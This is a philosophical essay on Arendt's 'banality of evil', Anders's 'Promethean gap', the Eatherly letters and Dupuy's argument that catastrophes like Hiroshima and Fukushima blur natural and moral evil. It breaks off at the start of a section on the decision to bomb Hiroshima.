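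Arendt saw Eichmann as a man who talked in stock phrases. He apologised to the court that officialese was his only language. Under the gallows he declared that he did not believe in life after death, then repeated a funeral phrase, telling the witnesses that they would all meet again. During the investigation he spent months complaining to his interrogator, a German Jew, that the SS had never promoted him beyond lieutenant colonel, and he seems to have expected sympathy. Arendt called this thoughtlessness, which she distinguished from stupidity. Eichmann could give a roughly correct version of Kant's moral law, but she thought he could not look at anything from another person's position. In her view, he had no motive except his career, and he "never realized what he was doing".

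Arendt and her former teacher Karl Jaspers had discussed the word "banality" much earlier, in an exchange that Chignell (2019) quotes in *Evil, Unintelligibility, Radicality*. In 1946 Jaspers objected to her view that Nazi guilt went beyond all criminal guilt, because such guilt takes on a "satanic greatness". He wanted people to see the Nazis in their "total banality", and he compared them to bacteria, which can wipe out nations but are still only bacteria. Arendt was not yet persuaded. In 1951 she wrote to him that the greatest evils have nothing to do with sinful motives we can understand, and that they somehow consist in making human beings superfluous. She had therefore stopped explaining the worst crimes by wicked motives ten years before she saw Eichmann, and after the trial she also stopped looking for a deep explanation to replace them.

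The comparison with bacteria is risky because bacteria can't be held responsible for the harm they do. Jaspers only meant to deny the Nazis any grandeur. According to Chignell, he held firmly that evil comes from human choices, for which people can be held responsible.

Arendt applied the word "banality" to Eichmann, never to his crime, which she thought had no precedent. She rejected both the popular conclusion that there is an Eichmann in every one of us and his plea that he had been a cog in a machine. At the end of her book on his trial, she writes the speech she thinks the judges should have made to him. In it she says that obedience and support are the same thing in politics, and that he must hang. She did not think all the perpetrators were like him. *Auschwitz on Trial*, her 1966 essay on the Frankfurt trial of Auschwitz personnel, describes twenty months of "grotesquely unrepentant,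 aggressive behavior" from the defendants, some of whom had tortured prisoners for pleasure, without orders.

In her epilogue, Arendt says that modern legal systems assume nobody commits a crime without intending to do wrong. Eichmann, as she saw him, fits this assumption badly. She then turns to much older ideas, in the words of the American legal scholar Yosal Rogat: a great crime offends against nature, the earth cries out for vengeance, and only punishment can restore the harmony the criminal has disturbed. Dupuy quotes the passage as something Arendt resolved to say when our moral categories failed. But she introduces it by saying that we reject such ideas and consider them barbaric. She then adds that Israel had in fact brought Eichmann to justice because of them, and that they were the best justification for hanging him.

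Dupuy also uses the passage to introduce his claim that people are tempted to think of great crimes as natural events, but the passage suggests the opposite. In Rogat's formula a great crime injures nature, and such an injury requires a culprit even more than an ordinary crime does, whereas no one thinks the earth cries out for vengeance after an earthquake.

### Eichmann in Argentina

Historians have since shown that Arendt was wrong to think Eichmann had no fanatical hatred of Jews. The German philosopher and historian Bettina Stangneth made the fullest case in *Eichmann Before Jerusalem* (2011, English edition 2014). In 1957 Eichmann spent months talking to a circle of Nazi sympathisers in Buenos Aires while Willem Sassen, a Dutch journalist and former SS man, recorded them. Stangneth studied the surviving tapes and transcripts, as well as Eichmann's manuscripts from those years. Eichmann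 told the group that he had been a cautious bureaucrat but also a fanatical fighter for his own blood. He said he would have been satisfied if the Nazis had killed all 10.3 million Jews on their statisticians' list, and he regretted that they had not.

Stangneth concludes that Eichmann was playing the role of a dull functionary in the glass booth to save his life. Arendt knew only a small part of the Argentine material. She knew that Eichmann had boasted of being ready to jump into his grave laughing because he had millions of Jews on his conscience, but she attributed the boast to vanity.

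They also differ over what Eichmann did in Hungary. In 1944 his unit helped to deport more than 400,000 Jews in about two months. That autumn his superior Heinrich Himmler wanted the killing to stop, and Eichmann resisted. Arendt argued that he was obeying his conscience, since he regarded Hitler's will as the law and Himmler's orders as illegal. Her reading is ingenious and can be defended on the trial record alone, but the Sassen tapes support a simpler explanation, that he wanted the Jews of Budapest dead.

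Some of Arendt's defenders reply that a fanatic can be thoughtless too, because an ideology gives its followers stock phrases and lets them avoid considering anyone else's point of view. They are right, and her description of how Eichmann talked can stand. But if he hated the Jews and wanted to kill them, we no longer need his thoughtlessness to explain his crimes.

The verdict of Christopher Browning, an American historian of the Holocaust, seems to me the fairest, though one need not accept all of it.

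Browning thinks Arendt's idea fits many perpetrators but not Eichmann, who could deceive her partly because so many men really were the kind he was pretending to be. Browning's own study *Ordinary Men* (1992) follows a battalion of middle-aged reserve policemen from Hamburg. In July 1942 their commander ordered them to shoot about 1,500 Jews at Józefów in Poland, and offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. Only about a dozen stepped forward at first. Browning explains the others' conduct mainly by conformity and deference. Daniel Goldhagen, who used many of the same records, believes instead that they killed because they thought Jews deserved to die.

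If Browning is even partly right, people with no exceptional hatred can take part in mass murder, so this part of Arendt's general claim holds. But they took part in a plan that other people had made out of hatred. The Holocaust needed both committed and compliant people, and Eichmann was one of the committed. The Holocaust is therefore a poor example of a great crime without great malice.

### Anders on making and imagining

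Anders's argument began with machines. He had worked in a factory while in exile in California, and in 1956 he published *The Obsolescence of the Human*, a book on how people had fallen behind their own products. He set out the moral side of the argument in 1957 in a short newspaper piece, "Commandments in the Atomic Age", which reappears in *Burning Conscience* (1962), his correspondence with the American pilot Claude Eatherly.

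Anders's starting point is that people can now do more than they can imagine, whereas they used to take the opposite for granted. He called the difference the "Promethean gap", after the Titan who gave human beings fire.

Feeling falls even further behind than imagination. At best, Anders writes, we can repent the murder of one man, and perhaps we can imagine the murder of ten, but destroying a hundred thousand people causes us no difficulty. Imagination and feeling normally hold us back. Someone about to hit a child pictures the child's pain and stops, but if he can neither picture the harm nor feel anything about it, he has lost both restraints. Anders concludes that "the more boundless the deeds, the smaller the hindrance." In *La condition atomique*, a review of Anders's writings on Hiroshima, Grandjean writes that our inhibitions are themselves inhibited.

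Anders had noticed something similar about guilt when he visited the ruins of Berlin a few years earlier. In his notes from 1952–53, which Pollmann quotes in *The Second Death*, Anders says that guilt is harder to see the more victims it has. He says only small guilt stays visible, while vast guilt "buries itself under its consequences".

Anders's argument does not quite prove that the hindrance to killing gets smaller as the number of victims grows. If our horror stopped growing at ten victims, killing a hundred thousand people would horrify us about as much as killing ten, which is far too little but still more than killing one. A limit on feeling therefore cannot explain why the hindrance would decrease.

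In Anders's account, people kill on that scale through machines and organisations, which turn acting into what he calls "co-acting", or into merely releasing something. A man presses a button or approves a timetable, and the effect happens out of his sight. In his 1956 book, Anders argues that no machine stands alone, because each is only a screw in the system of machines. The worker is in much the same position. The division of labour also gives him a reason not to ask questions. He is not allowed to meddle in another department's business, and he soon feels that he need not worry about it. Anders also argues that industrial societies have taught people to think of work as clean whatever it produces. A man who would refuse to commit a murder may therefore conscientiously carry out his part of one as a job.

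So distance plausibly explains more than numbers do in the case of bomber crews and railway officials. But the policemen at Józefów shot their victims one at a time, from behind and from a few inches away, so no gap between making and imagining protected them. Distance makes mass killing easier but is evidently not necessary for it, since most of the policemen went on even though many felt sick.

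Anders did not think the gap excused anyone. He told his readers to stretch their imagination until it could take in what they were doing, and to have the courage to be afraid. He also pointed out that we now know how far into the future our actions reach, and said that anyone who knows this and carries on as before is guilty of "criminal negligence", whether or not they intend the result. If moral evil includes negligence, then very little of the harm done by modern technology counts as natural evil on Anders's view.

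Anders made the same argument to Eichmann's son Klaus in a 1964 open letter, *We sons of Eichmann*. He warned that the machinery of extermination did not disappear with the Nazis. All of us, he argued, are children of the same world, in which people may work as cogs without resisting or even noticing, and anyone could become an Eichmann. Arendt had refused to say that everyone was a potential Eichmann. Anders was describing a limit that everyone shares, whereas she was describing a failure to think, which a person can avoid. She stressed that some people in the same circumstances had avoided it.

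Yet Anders was harder on Eichmann himself than Arendt was. In May 1961, during the trial, he wrote to the pilot that Eichmann could not claim to have been an office clerk who had no idea what his files meant. Eichmann had sat in the conferences where the organisers discussed the extermination over cognac, and he had gone to watch some of the killing. Anders says that ignorance would not have excused him anyway. Anders therefore avoided Arendt's mistake, but Eichmann does not illustrate the gap very well, because he had seen for himself what he was doing.

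### The letters with Claude Eatherly

Anders found a better example in Major Claude Eatherly. On 6 August 1945 Eatherly commanded the *Straight Flush*, the weather plane that flew to Hiroshima ahead of the *Enola Gay* and reported that conditions were good enough to bomb. By 1959 he was in a military hospital in Waco, Texas. According to the foreword of *Burning Conscience*, he had tried twice to kill himself, had forged a cheque for a small sum, and had held up cashiers without taking the money. Anders read about him in an American magazine and wrote to him on 3 June 1959.

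In that first letter he tells Eatherly that people can now become "guiltlessly guilty", or *schuldlos schuldig* in German, as Bauer (2018) notes in *Schuldlos schuldig im Zeitalter technischer Fernwirkungen*. Anders means that a technical system can use us like screws in actions whose effects we cannot see and would disapprove of if we could imagine them. He thought this had happened to Eatherly and could happen to anyone tomorrow.

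Anders then explains why Eatherly cannot get over what he did. It is hard to live with having harmed even one person, and Anders puts the dead of Hiroshima at 200,000. "How should one repent 200,000?" he asks. Eatherly is bound to fail, but Anders finds the failure consoling because it shows that Eatherly is at least trying to catch up with what he did. Others had not tried. Joe Stiborik, the radar operator on the *Enola Gay*, said that for him it was just a bigger bomb. President Truman, looking back on his seventy-fifth birthday, said his only regret was not marrying sooner. Anders even argues that Eatherly turned to forgery and hold-ups because Americans insisted on treating him as innocent, or as a hero, and he needed to commit crimes that they would recognise as crimes.

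"Guiltlessly guilty" makes sense if we separate blame from answerability. Anders does not blame Eatherly, who on his account was young and did not understand his part in the operation, but he thinks Eatherly has to answer for it. In an open letter to President Kennedy in January 1961, Anders writes that morally there is no such thing as mere co-acting. He argues that we must answer for what we do as members of a team as well as for what we do alone, and that what we do in a team usually matters much more, because most people's private wrongs are trivial by comparison. He presents Eatherly as the opposite of Eichmann, because Eatherly accused himself of having been a cog, while Eichmann used this as his defence.

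Two days before the mission, Eatherly and the other crew members heard at a briefing that the new bomb would probably destroy almost everything within three miles. Nobody told them that it was an atomic bomb, and they can hardly have expected the radiation sickness. But anyone who heard that figure knew that a city was about to burn, even if he could not picture it. Anders often writes as though Eatherly had been ignorant, though his theory needs only the weaker claim that Eatherly could not imagine what he knew.

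The Spectator (1962) wrote that Anders's philosophy belonged in pulpits rather than in schools of logic. In 1964 the American journalist William Bradford Huie published *The Hiroshima Pilot*, which Bauer says cast considerable doubt on Eatherly's account. Huie argued that Eatherly had shown no sign of remorse in the first years after the war, and that his troubles had other causes. Anders was not convinced. In May 1964 he sent Bertrand Russell a letter about Huie's book, now in the Russell Archives, with an enclosure called "Debunking the Debunker".

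That summer Dieter E. Zimmer reviewed the affair in the German weekly *Die Zeit*, in an article that Bauer quotes at length. Zimmer accepted that Anders may have been wrong to see in Eatherly the new human being of the technical age, caught up in processes too large for his imagination or sense of responsibility, but added that such people do populate the world. Browning made a very similar point about Arendt's account of Eichmann, that the kind of person she described exists but Eichmann was a doubtful example.

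### The Hiroshima diary and the meaning of "without wickedness"

In 1958, the year before he wrote to Eatherly, Anders went to Japan for an international congress against nuclear weapons. He talked to survivors in Hiroshima and Nagasaki and published his diary of the journey in 1959 as *The Man on the Bridge*. In an entry that Dupuy builds on, Anders writes that the survivors never mention the culprits or say that human beings caused the event. He finds it "beyond understanding" that they seem to bear no grudge, although they are the victims of the greatest of crimes. He says they constantly speak of the disaster as if it had been an earthquake, an asteroid or a tsunami.

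The word "tsunami" has a special force for Dupuy because a real tsunami set off the nuclear accident at Fukushima. But Anders wrote in German and Dupuy in French, and Dupuy's article does not give the German, so "tsunami" may be a translator's word for what Anders called a flood or a tidal wave. The link to Fukushima adds no evidence for the point about Hiroshima, which would be just as strong if the survivors had compared the bomb only to an earthquake.

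The entry is also one visitor's impression of how some survivors talked to a foreigner, and it doesn't settle what they thought. A letter that thirty young women from Hiroshima sent to Eatherly in July 1959 gives a different impression. Anders quotes them assuring Eatherly that they now felt no enmity towards him personally, and that he was "also a victim like us". Unlike victims of an earthquake, the women knew that someone had done this to them, and they had decided not to hate one of the men involved.

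Anders thought that hatred was disappearing among both perpetrators and victims. *Philosophy of Catastrophe* (Tonaki, Ichinose and colleagues, 2022) summarises his view that those who act feel less and less guilt, their victims feel less and less desire for revenge, and a catastrophe that people caused seems to fall from the sky. In his diary, Anders compares the bombing of Nagasaki and the gas chambers to killing flies with insecticide, which is a technical operation and not a fight. Dupuy took his title from another of Anders's remarks, that as the world becomes apocalyptic it looks like a paradise of "murderers without wickedness and victims without hatred".

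"Without wickedness" could mean that the murderers feel no hatred, that they intend no harm, or that they do not grasp the harm they do. Each can be true when the others are false.

A lack of hatred is the easiest to believe in, at least for bomber crews, but it makes little moral difference. A hired killer who has nothing against his victim is still a murderer. Grandjean also doubts that modern war has become as passionless as Anders supposed. Because people now disapprove of force, governments that want to use it have to present their cause as absolutely vital, which stirs up hatred again. Comparing the gas chambers to the use of insecticide captures how the killing worked but leaves out why the Nazis chose these victims.

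A person can fail to grasp a harm because they don't know the facts, or because they know them but can't picture them. Someone who could not have known the facts has a real excuse. Being unable to picture them is a much weaker excuse, since it would excuse every general who reads a casualty estimate and gives the order. Anders's gap is almost entirely an inability to picture what one knows.

The absence of any intention to harm would matter most to the distinction between natural and moral evil, but people intended the harm at both Auschwitz and Hiroshima. Eichmann knew where the trains were going and wanted the passengers dead. The men who planned the attack on Hiroshima meant to destroy a city, whatever they felt about its inhabitants. Arendt and Anders make it plausible that many people helped carry out such plans without hatred and without picturing the result. To find a catastrophe that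 nobody intended, Dupuy has to turn to nuclear accidents and climate change.

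## Dupuy's argument that harm has come loose from intention

Dupuy has never set out his argument step by step. Afanasov (2020), in *"Mourning for the Future", or the Cartography of Apocalypse*, a review of the Russian edition of the 2005 book, counts the lack of clearly stated conclusions among its serious faults. But the book, the essay on Hurricane Katrina and the Tokyo lecture on Fukushima have enough in common for us to extract five premises:

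1. Some crimes are so large that people cannot judge them, and describe them as nature's work instead.
2. Since Rousseau, people have also described natural disasters as human work.
3. Technology now starts irreversible processes in nature, and mostly nobody wants or expects the results.
4. The greatest threats now come from people who mean well.
5. In the Christian West, people traditionally recognised evil only where somebody intended it.

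Dupuy concludes that evil no longer depends on the intentions of those who commit it. In a later essay, *Faut-il critiquer le principe de précaution* (Dupuy, 2010), he adds that natural and moral catastrophes will become increasingly hard to tell apart.

We could accept either conclusion without the other. A hotel guest who falls asleep with a lit cigarette may burn the building down without meaning any harm, but nobody would class that fire with one started by lightning. So even if the greatest harms no longer depend on an intention to harm, people may still be able to tell natural evil from moral evil. The premises about crimes and disasters describe how people talk, while those about technology and good intentions describe how the harm comes about.

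### Crimes described as disasters, and disasters as crimes

In *A Short Treatise on the Metaphysics of Tsunamis* (the book's English title), Dupuy (2005) argues that when a crime is unbearably great, people lose much of their ability to judge it. They can no longer ask, in the moral sense, why it happened. In a passage quoted by Afanasov, Dupuy says that only causes are left, as blind and meaningless as those that make a wave carry off one life and spare another.

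Dupuy's evidence for this naturalisation of evil is thin. Apart from Anders's diary, in which survivors of Hiroshima compare the bomb to a tsunami, he relies mainly on the word *shoah*. He told his Tokyo audience that the Jews of Europe had replaced "holocaust" with *shoah*, which he said means a natural disaster, particularly a tidal wave. The Hebrew word is much broader, and in the Bible it usually means ruin or devastation. It can suggest violent weather, and translators often render it as "storm" where Ezekiel says that an invading army will come like a *shoah*. But the danger there is from soldiers, as it is in Isaiah, who warns of a *shoah* from far away and a few lines later names the Assyrians as the rod of God's anger.

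The history of the word "Shoah" doesn't support Dupuy's argument either. Jews in Palestine were already using it in 1940 for what was happening to the Jews of Poland. Many people later preferred it to "holocaust", which comes from the Greek for a burnt offering, because they did not want to call mass murder a sacrifice. Israelis call the genocide the Shoah, and Israel still held Eichmann responsible for his part in it and hanged him.

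But even if most survivors of Auschwitz and Hiroshima had come to think of these events as natural, that would not make them natural, because the difference between natural and moral evil depends on whether somebody is accountable for the harm. Similarly, forgery becomes more dangerous when shoppers cannot tell a forged banknote from a genuine one, but the note is still a forgery because of who printed it.

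Dupuy might reply that moral distinctions depend on us more than banknotes do, since a society in which nobody accused anyone would in practice have lost the distinction. That is a fair reply, but showing that any society has reached this point would take much more than a few survivors' turns of phrase.

Dupuy has better evidence that people now treat natural disasters as human ones. Apart from Katrina, he mentions the 2004 tsunami, which Thailand's coral reefs and coastal mangroves might have slowed if tourism, fish farming, building and a warming climate had not destroyed so many of them. He grants that critics had good reasons to call the tsunami man-made. After Fukushima, he heard people say that Japan should never have built nuclear power stations on coasts exposed to earthquakes and tsunamis.

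But people who say such things are using the distinction between natural and moral evil. A coroner who changes a verdict from accident to murder moves a death from one class to the other, which he could not do if the classes had merged. Dupuy uses the distinction too. Afanasov relates that when someone first asked Dupuy to comment on the 2004 tsunami, he answered that he had nothing to say, because he wrote about catastrophes for which human beings were directly or indirectly responsible.

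Rousseau probably did not start the habit of blaming people for disasters, either. *La passion des catastrophes* (2009), an essay on the history of catastrophes, finds that in 2000, as in 1600, people coped with calamities by accusing themselves of a collective fault, though they now blamed their way of life rather than sin. One advantage of the newer accusation is that engineers and biologists can check it, for example by studying whether the loss of a mangrove swamp let floodwater through.

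So neither habit of speech shows that the distinction has disappeared. If people sometimes excuse the guilty and sometimes accuse the innocent, they are misapplying the distinction, which means it still exists.

### Arendt on fabrication and action

Dupuy's account of technology is a more serious argument. It comes from *The Human Condition* (1958), in which Arendt distinguishes fabrication (*poiesis* in Greek) from action (*praxis*). A carpenter who makes a table knows roughly how it will look before he starts. His work stops when the table is finished, and he can break it up if he dislikes it. Action takes place among other people, as when someone founds a city or starts a revolt, and they respond in ways that person can neither predict nor undo. In *Existe-t-il encore des catastrophes naturelles*, Dupuy says that fabrication has an end in both senses of the word, a goal and a stopping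 point, and that action has neither.

Arendt thought that scientists had begun to act into nature. At first they only observed it, then they ran experiments, which provoke natural processes under conditions the experimenter chooses, and finally they learned to start processes that would never have happened on Earth without them. Dupuy (2005) quotes her at length on these "processes of no return" in *The Ethics of Technology before the Apocalypse*, a lecture he gave at Innsbruck three months after Katrina. She thought people had turned to making things partly to escape the uncertainty of dealing with one another, but had ended up bringing the same uncertainty into nature.

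On these terms, the droughts and cyclones that Dupuy expects us to cause will be results of action, not fabrication. He admits that people have always had to live with actions that turned against them like foreign powers. He suggests that religion, tragedy and politics grew out of this experience as ways to limit the danger. But he thinks our ability to start such processes in nature itself is new, and that it is a fatal mistake to expect more technology to contain them.

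By Dupuy's own account, then, harm stopped depending on intention thousands of years ago, and only the reach of our actions has changed. Even this change is partly one of scale. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a settler in the Australian colony of Victoria, started an irreversible process in nature with almost no technology when he released about two dozen rabbits to hunt. Their descendants overran much of the continent.

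Still, Arendt gives a reason to worry about such processes that Dupuy could have made more of. She thought people have two remedies for the uncertainty of action. They can forgive one another for what they cannot undo, and they can make promises, which give the future some stability. Both remedies work only between people, so when we act into nature, for example by changing the climate or running a nuclear reactor, we lose the means by which people have managed the consequences of their actions.

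But a person who starts something he cannot stop usually has a greater duty to be careful. If a walker lights a fire on a dry heath, we do not excuse him because nobody could have predicted which farm would burn. When Dupuy says that we mostly neither want nor know what we are setting off, he also fails to distinguish foreseen from unforeseen harm. Yet in *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*, he says that scientists had made the dramatic consequences of global warming known more than a quarter of a century earlier. He adds that people in the past did not know what they were doing, and that our moral position is therefore different from theirs.

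At Innsbruck, Dupuy gave an example in which people plan to lose control. In 1948 the mathematician John von Neumann conjectured that above a certain threshold of complexity, machines could produce machines more complex than themselves. He thought their builder would feel as helpless before them as we do before complex natural phenomena. Dupuy sees the same ambition in engineers who hope to build living things from scratch. He predicts that they will know they have succeeded when their creations surprise them, so that humanity will lose control "neither by error nor by terror" but by design. This prospect is alarming, but it hardly shows that harm no longer has an author, because an engineer who sets out to make something he cannot predict has made a choice that we can ask him to defend.

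### Good intentions and Illich's counterproductivity

In Goethe's *Faust*, the devil Mephistopheles introduces himself as part of a force that always wills evil and always does good. Dupuy reverses the line and says that modern technology belongs to a force that always wills good and always does evil. He takes this idea from Ivan Illich (1926–2002), an Austrian-born priest and critic of industrial society he had worked with in the 1970s.

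Illich argued that an institution can grow so large that it defeats its own purpose, which he called counterproductivity. His best-known example is the car. In *Energy and Equity* (1974) he estimated that the typical American man gave more than 1,600 hours a year to his car, including the hours he worked to pay for it, and travelled 7,500 miles in it. This comes to less than five miles an hour, not much faster than walking. Nobody intended this result. Drivers wanted to save time, and car makers and road builders wanted to help them.

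In his lecture, Dupuy uses the word for any case in which the intention to do good produces evil, including Fukushima. This stretches Illich's idea a good deal. Cars waste time even when they work as intended, because so many people use them, whereas the reactors at Fukushima did harm because they stopped working properly. An opponent of nuclear power could argue that the whole industry defeats its purpose, if that purpose is the "peace, health and prosperity" in the International Atomic Energy Agency's mission. But he would have to weigh the harm from accidents and waste against the electricity produced and the coal left unburned, as Illich weighed hours against miles. Dupuy does not attempt this in the lecture.

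In his 2006 book on Chernobyl, Dupuy assumed that the international officials responsible for atomic energy were honest and competent, and French anti-nuclear activists sent him death threats for it. He thinks they misunderstood him, because in his view this assumption makes our situation look as grave as possible. We could expose crooked officials and appoint better people, but the replacements for honest and competent ones will behave the same way. Criticism won't reach such officials either, because they know they mean well and cannot see why anyone attacks them. Dupuy therefore tells opponents of nuclear power that they weaken their case when they portray its managers as villains. "The intentions of those who rule us do not matter," he says, because the danger lies in the situation.

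This is largely sensible as advice to campaigners, but it is weaker as evidence about the world, because Dupuy calls the officials' honesty a bet and does not try to establish it. He also says that anyone in charge of nuclear power today must have a frame of mind in which ethical questions are separate and secondary, and he calls this the main source of the evil. But a habit of setting ethical questions aside is a personal fault, and a person can correct it. Arendt said much the same about thoughtlessness. Dupuy therefore still finds fault with the officials, but for what they fail to think about rather than for what they want.

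Dupuy believes he has broken with tradition because he thinks Western culture, under the influence of Christianity, recognised evil only where somebody intended it. This is true of some of Augustine's arguments, but the Bible contains an older and stricter view, which holds people responsible for some deaths they did not intend. Under the law in Exodus, if an ox gores someone to death, its owner goes free. But if the ox has gored before, and the owner was warned and did not keep it in, he must die too. Deuteronomy tells anyone who builds a house to put a parapet round the roof, so that he will not be guilty of a death if somebody falls off.

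Susan Neiman, whose book on evil Dupuy cites, thinks that the tradition broke down at Auschwitz. According to a review in Australian Book Review, she thinks the most devastating thing the camps revealed is that we cannot rely on a clear idea of the part intention plays in evil. The reviewer admires her history but finds her too casual about analysing concepts, and that criticism applies here. Even if we cannot say exactly how much intention adds to a crime, we can still be sure that it adds something. Legal systems punish murder more severely than manslaughter on that basis.

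### Hiroshima, the tsunami and Fukushima

Dupuy brings these strands together by comparing three events. The day after the March 2011 earthquake, he guessed that the Japanese would connect Fukushima with Hiroshima, and he later learned that the novelist Haruki Murakami had called Fukushima the country's second nuclear disaster. He says the connection seems scandalous to a Westerner at first, since one event was an act of war and the other an accident at a power station. He classifies the three events as follows.

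| Event | Kind of catastrophe | Where the evil came from, according to Dupuy |
|---|---|---|
| Bombing of Hiroshima, 1945 | Moral | The intention to do evil |
| Tsunami, March 2011 | Natural | No intention |
| Fukushima nuclear accident, March 2011 | Industrial and technological | The intention to do good |

He then argues that the differences are disappearing. Hiroshima had only been compared to a tsunami, but at Fukushima a real one woke what he calls the nuclear tiger. He imagines Nature telling humanity that it had tried to hide its own evil behind her violence, and that she was now taking it at its word. He notes that the Mariana Islands were among the first places to evacuate before the wave, and that the bombers had taken off for Hiroshima from one of them, Tinian. This reminds him of the Book of Revelation, where, as he reads it, human chaos and the violence of nature become indistinguishable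 at the end of time.

These associations may explain why Fukushima frightened people so much, which is partly what Dupuy wants to explain, but they do not make the events more alike. The table even suggests the opposite of his conclusion, because he distinguishes Hiroshima from Fukushima by what people intended. He could not do this if intention no longer mattered to our understanding of evil.

Dupuy says that the bombing of Hiroshima was intended, so he cannot use it as an example of evil without an intention to harm. In a lecture at Innsbruck six years earlier, he had avoided this difficulty by calling the bombing "not a decision at all". He relied on the American historian Barton Bernstein, who found that using the bomb was the one option Truman's advisers never examined, because they took it for granted. The two lectures are hard to reconcile, and the later one is closer to the truth,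 because people can intend what they have never debated, as a family does when it goes to church every Sunday without discussing it.

"The intention to do evil" is also ambiguous. The men who planned the attack would have said that they did it to end the war, and one of the planes on the mission was called *Necessary Evil*. They believed they meant well, just as the managers of a power station do. The moral difference is that the planners needed people to die to achieve their aim, and the managers did not. Dupuy's contrast between good and evil intentions misses this difference, which matters more than how either group saw itself.

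The French philosopher Jean-Luc Nancy goes further than Dupuy. *Catastrophe as a philosophical issue* (Tonaki, 2022) explains his view that natural, technical, financial and political causes were so entangled at Fukushima that we can no longer distinguish natural catastrophes from industrial ones. Nancy calls this the equivalence of catastrophes. But entangled causes are common even in small accidents. If a driver with worn tyres skids on ice, the driver is still responsible for the tyres, even though nobody is responsible for the ice. Likewise, somebody was responsible for choosing the site at Fukushima, although nobody caused the earthquake.

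### Evil as a fate that we may avoid

Dupuy has a practical reason for wanting us to see evil as something outside ourselves. He thinks we fail to prevent catastrophes because we do not believe what we know. Ordinary warnings present a disaster as one possibility among others, so people easily assume it won't happen. He proposes that we instead regard the catastrophe as our fate, already fixed in the future, and imagine looking back at the present after it has happened. He calls this enlightened doomsaying.

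Dupuy's model is a story by Anders about Noah, who is tired of having his warnings ignored. Noah puts on mourning clothes and goes into the city. When people ask who has died, he tells them that they have, and that it happened tomorrow. That evening a carpenter comes to his workshop and offers to help him build an ark, "so that it may become false."

Dupuy himself raises the objection that nobody can avoid a fate. If our destruction were certain, it would be pointless to warn anyone. He answers with the example of nuclear deterrence. During the Cold War, he says in *Faut-il critiquer le principe de précaution*, neither side could credibly threaten to retaliate, since a leader whose country was already in ruins would gain nothing by destroying the rest of the world. But the weapons existed, and anyone who came too close to war might set them off by accident. The American philosopher David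 Lewis wrote that "you don't tangle with tigers". On Dupuy's reading, the tiger was the two sides' own violence, which they had come to see as something outside them, with no more malice than an earthquake. This fate could come about only through an accident, which may never happen, so Dupuy recommends believing in fate exactly as one believes in a fiction.

This is ingenious, but there is little evidence that it works. Dupuy mocks people who credit deterrence with saving the world, comparing them to a man who throws anti-elephant powder out of a train window and concludes that it works because there are no elephants on the line. The same objection could be made to Dupuy's own tiger. He quotes Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary during the Cuban missile crisis, who attributed our survival to luck.

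The proposal also fits awkwardly with the rest of his argument. When survivors speak of a bomb as if it were a tsunami, Dupuy takes this as a sign that they can no longer judge what happened to them, yet he calls it prudence when governments think of their own weapons as a force of nature. He can defend both judgements by distinguishing between looking back at a crime and looking ahead to a danger. A survivor who calls the bomb a tsunami leaves out the men who dropped it, whereas a government that fears its weapons as it would fear a tsunami may be slower to use them. But then the naturalisation of evil is good or bad depending on its effects, which we have to examine in each case.

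### What remains in dispute

Even if the distinction between natural and moral evil holds, people may still disagree about how to classify a catastrophe that nobody wanted. The answer depends largely on whether moral evil requires an intention to harm. Against Professional Philosophy's *Evil Does Not Exist* (2024) defends a strict view, on which the least case of real moral evil is fundamentally worse than the greatest case of any other wrongdoing. Someone who acts in order to make another person suffer is therefore worse than the biggest swindler, although the swindler may do far more damage. By this standard, a man who trips a stranger for fun does something fundamentally worse than a company that poisons a city through carelessness, and the accident at Fukushima was not a moral evil.

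The American philosopher Claudia Card took nearly the opposite view in *The Atrocity Paradigm* (2002). She defined evils as foreseeable, intolerable harms that result from culpable wrongdoing. Her list of the atrocities of her lifetime, quoted in a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, includes the Holocaust, Hiroshima, environmental poisoning and global warming. Under her definition, somebody must be at fault for an evil, even if nobody wanted the harm. If she is right, great evil can happen without malice, as Dupuy argues, but he has no reason to conclude that it has come to resemble an earthquake.

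People also disagree about whether anyone is responsible for a harm that nobody intended. In his essay on doomsaying, Dupuy writes that our responsibility is "all the more enormous" because we are the only cause of what will happen to us. But his "we" is humanity as a whole, which cannot be put on trial or resign from a post. For judging particular actions, Dupuy (2010), in *Penser les événements extrêmes*, appeals to moral luck, the idea that how we should judge an action may depend on results the agent could not control. When a catastrophe is possible and nobody can calculate the odds, he thinks it reasonable to wait and judge the action by what follows. This would make it harder for people to escape judgement by pleading ignorance. It would also condemn one person and acquit another who had taken the same risk, though neither could have known the outcome beforehand.

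The last dispute is over whether talk of fate warns people or excuses them. Dupuy means it as a warning. He told his Innsbruck audience that he rejects technological determinism because we always remain free to limit ourselves. Yet he ended his Tokyo lecture with an example of fate used as an excuse. When the Emperor of Japan declared war on the United States and Britain in December 1941, he said that the war had come about by necessity and asked, "Was it my will?" Dupuy found the quotation in a book by Hisayasu Nakagawa, who was discussing the political theorist Masao Maruyama's view that Japanese culture lets situations override individual wills. Dupuy wonders whether the West, by a long detour, has now arrived at the same way of thinking, for better or worse. Maruyama had been much more critical. In a 1949 essay on Japan's wartime leaders, he described how one defendant after another at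 the Tokyo war crimes trial claimed to have been against the war and merely gone along with events, and he called the result a system of irresponsibility.

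## The case that catastrophes have authors: Hiroshima and Fukushima

Maruyama's complaint about Japan's wartime leaders suggests a general reply to Dupuy. When those leaders said that events had carried them along, they were defending themselves, and the court had good reason to check whether this was true. Someone who believes that catastrophes have authors can treat all talk of fate and tsunamis with the same suspicion. Particular people made choices before the catastrophe, often in writing, and calling the result natural excuses them from explaining those choices.

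The Americans who bombed Hiroshima meant to destroy a city, but Dupuy once argued that nobody had decided to do it. Nobody meant any harm at Fukushima, so we have to ask whether someone should have expected the harm and could have prevented it.

### The decision to bomb Hiroshima

The closest thing to a presidential order to use the bomb is a directive of 25 July 1945, which General Thomas Handy, the acting army chief of staff, sent to the commander of the strategic air forces. Malloy (2009) points out in *Four Days in May* that President Truman signed neither this nor any other such order, and finds no evidence that any senior American official ever considered whether to use the bomb. They argued about how, where and when to use it, and we can trace who settled each question.

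Engineers settled part of the choice of target first. The Los Alamos laboratory had designed a weapon that would destroy mainly by blast, which does the most damage to light buildings standing close together, and these were common in Japanese cities. By December 1944 William Parsons, who headed the laboratory's ordnance division, was asking only which city to destroy first.

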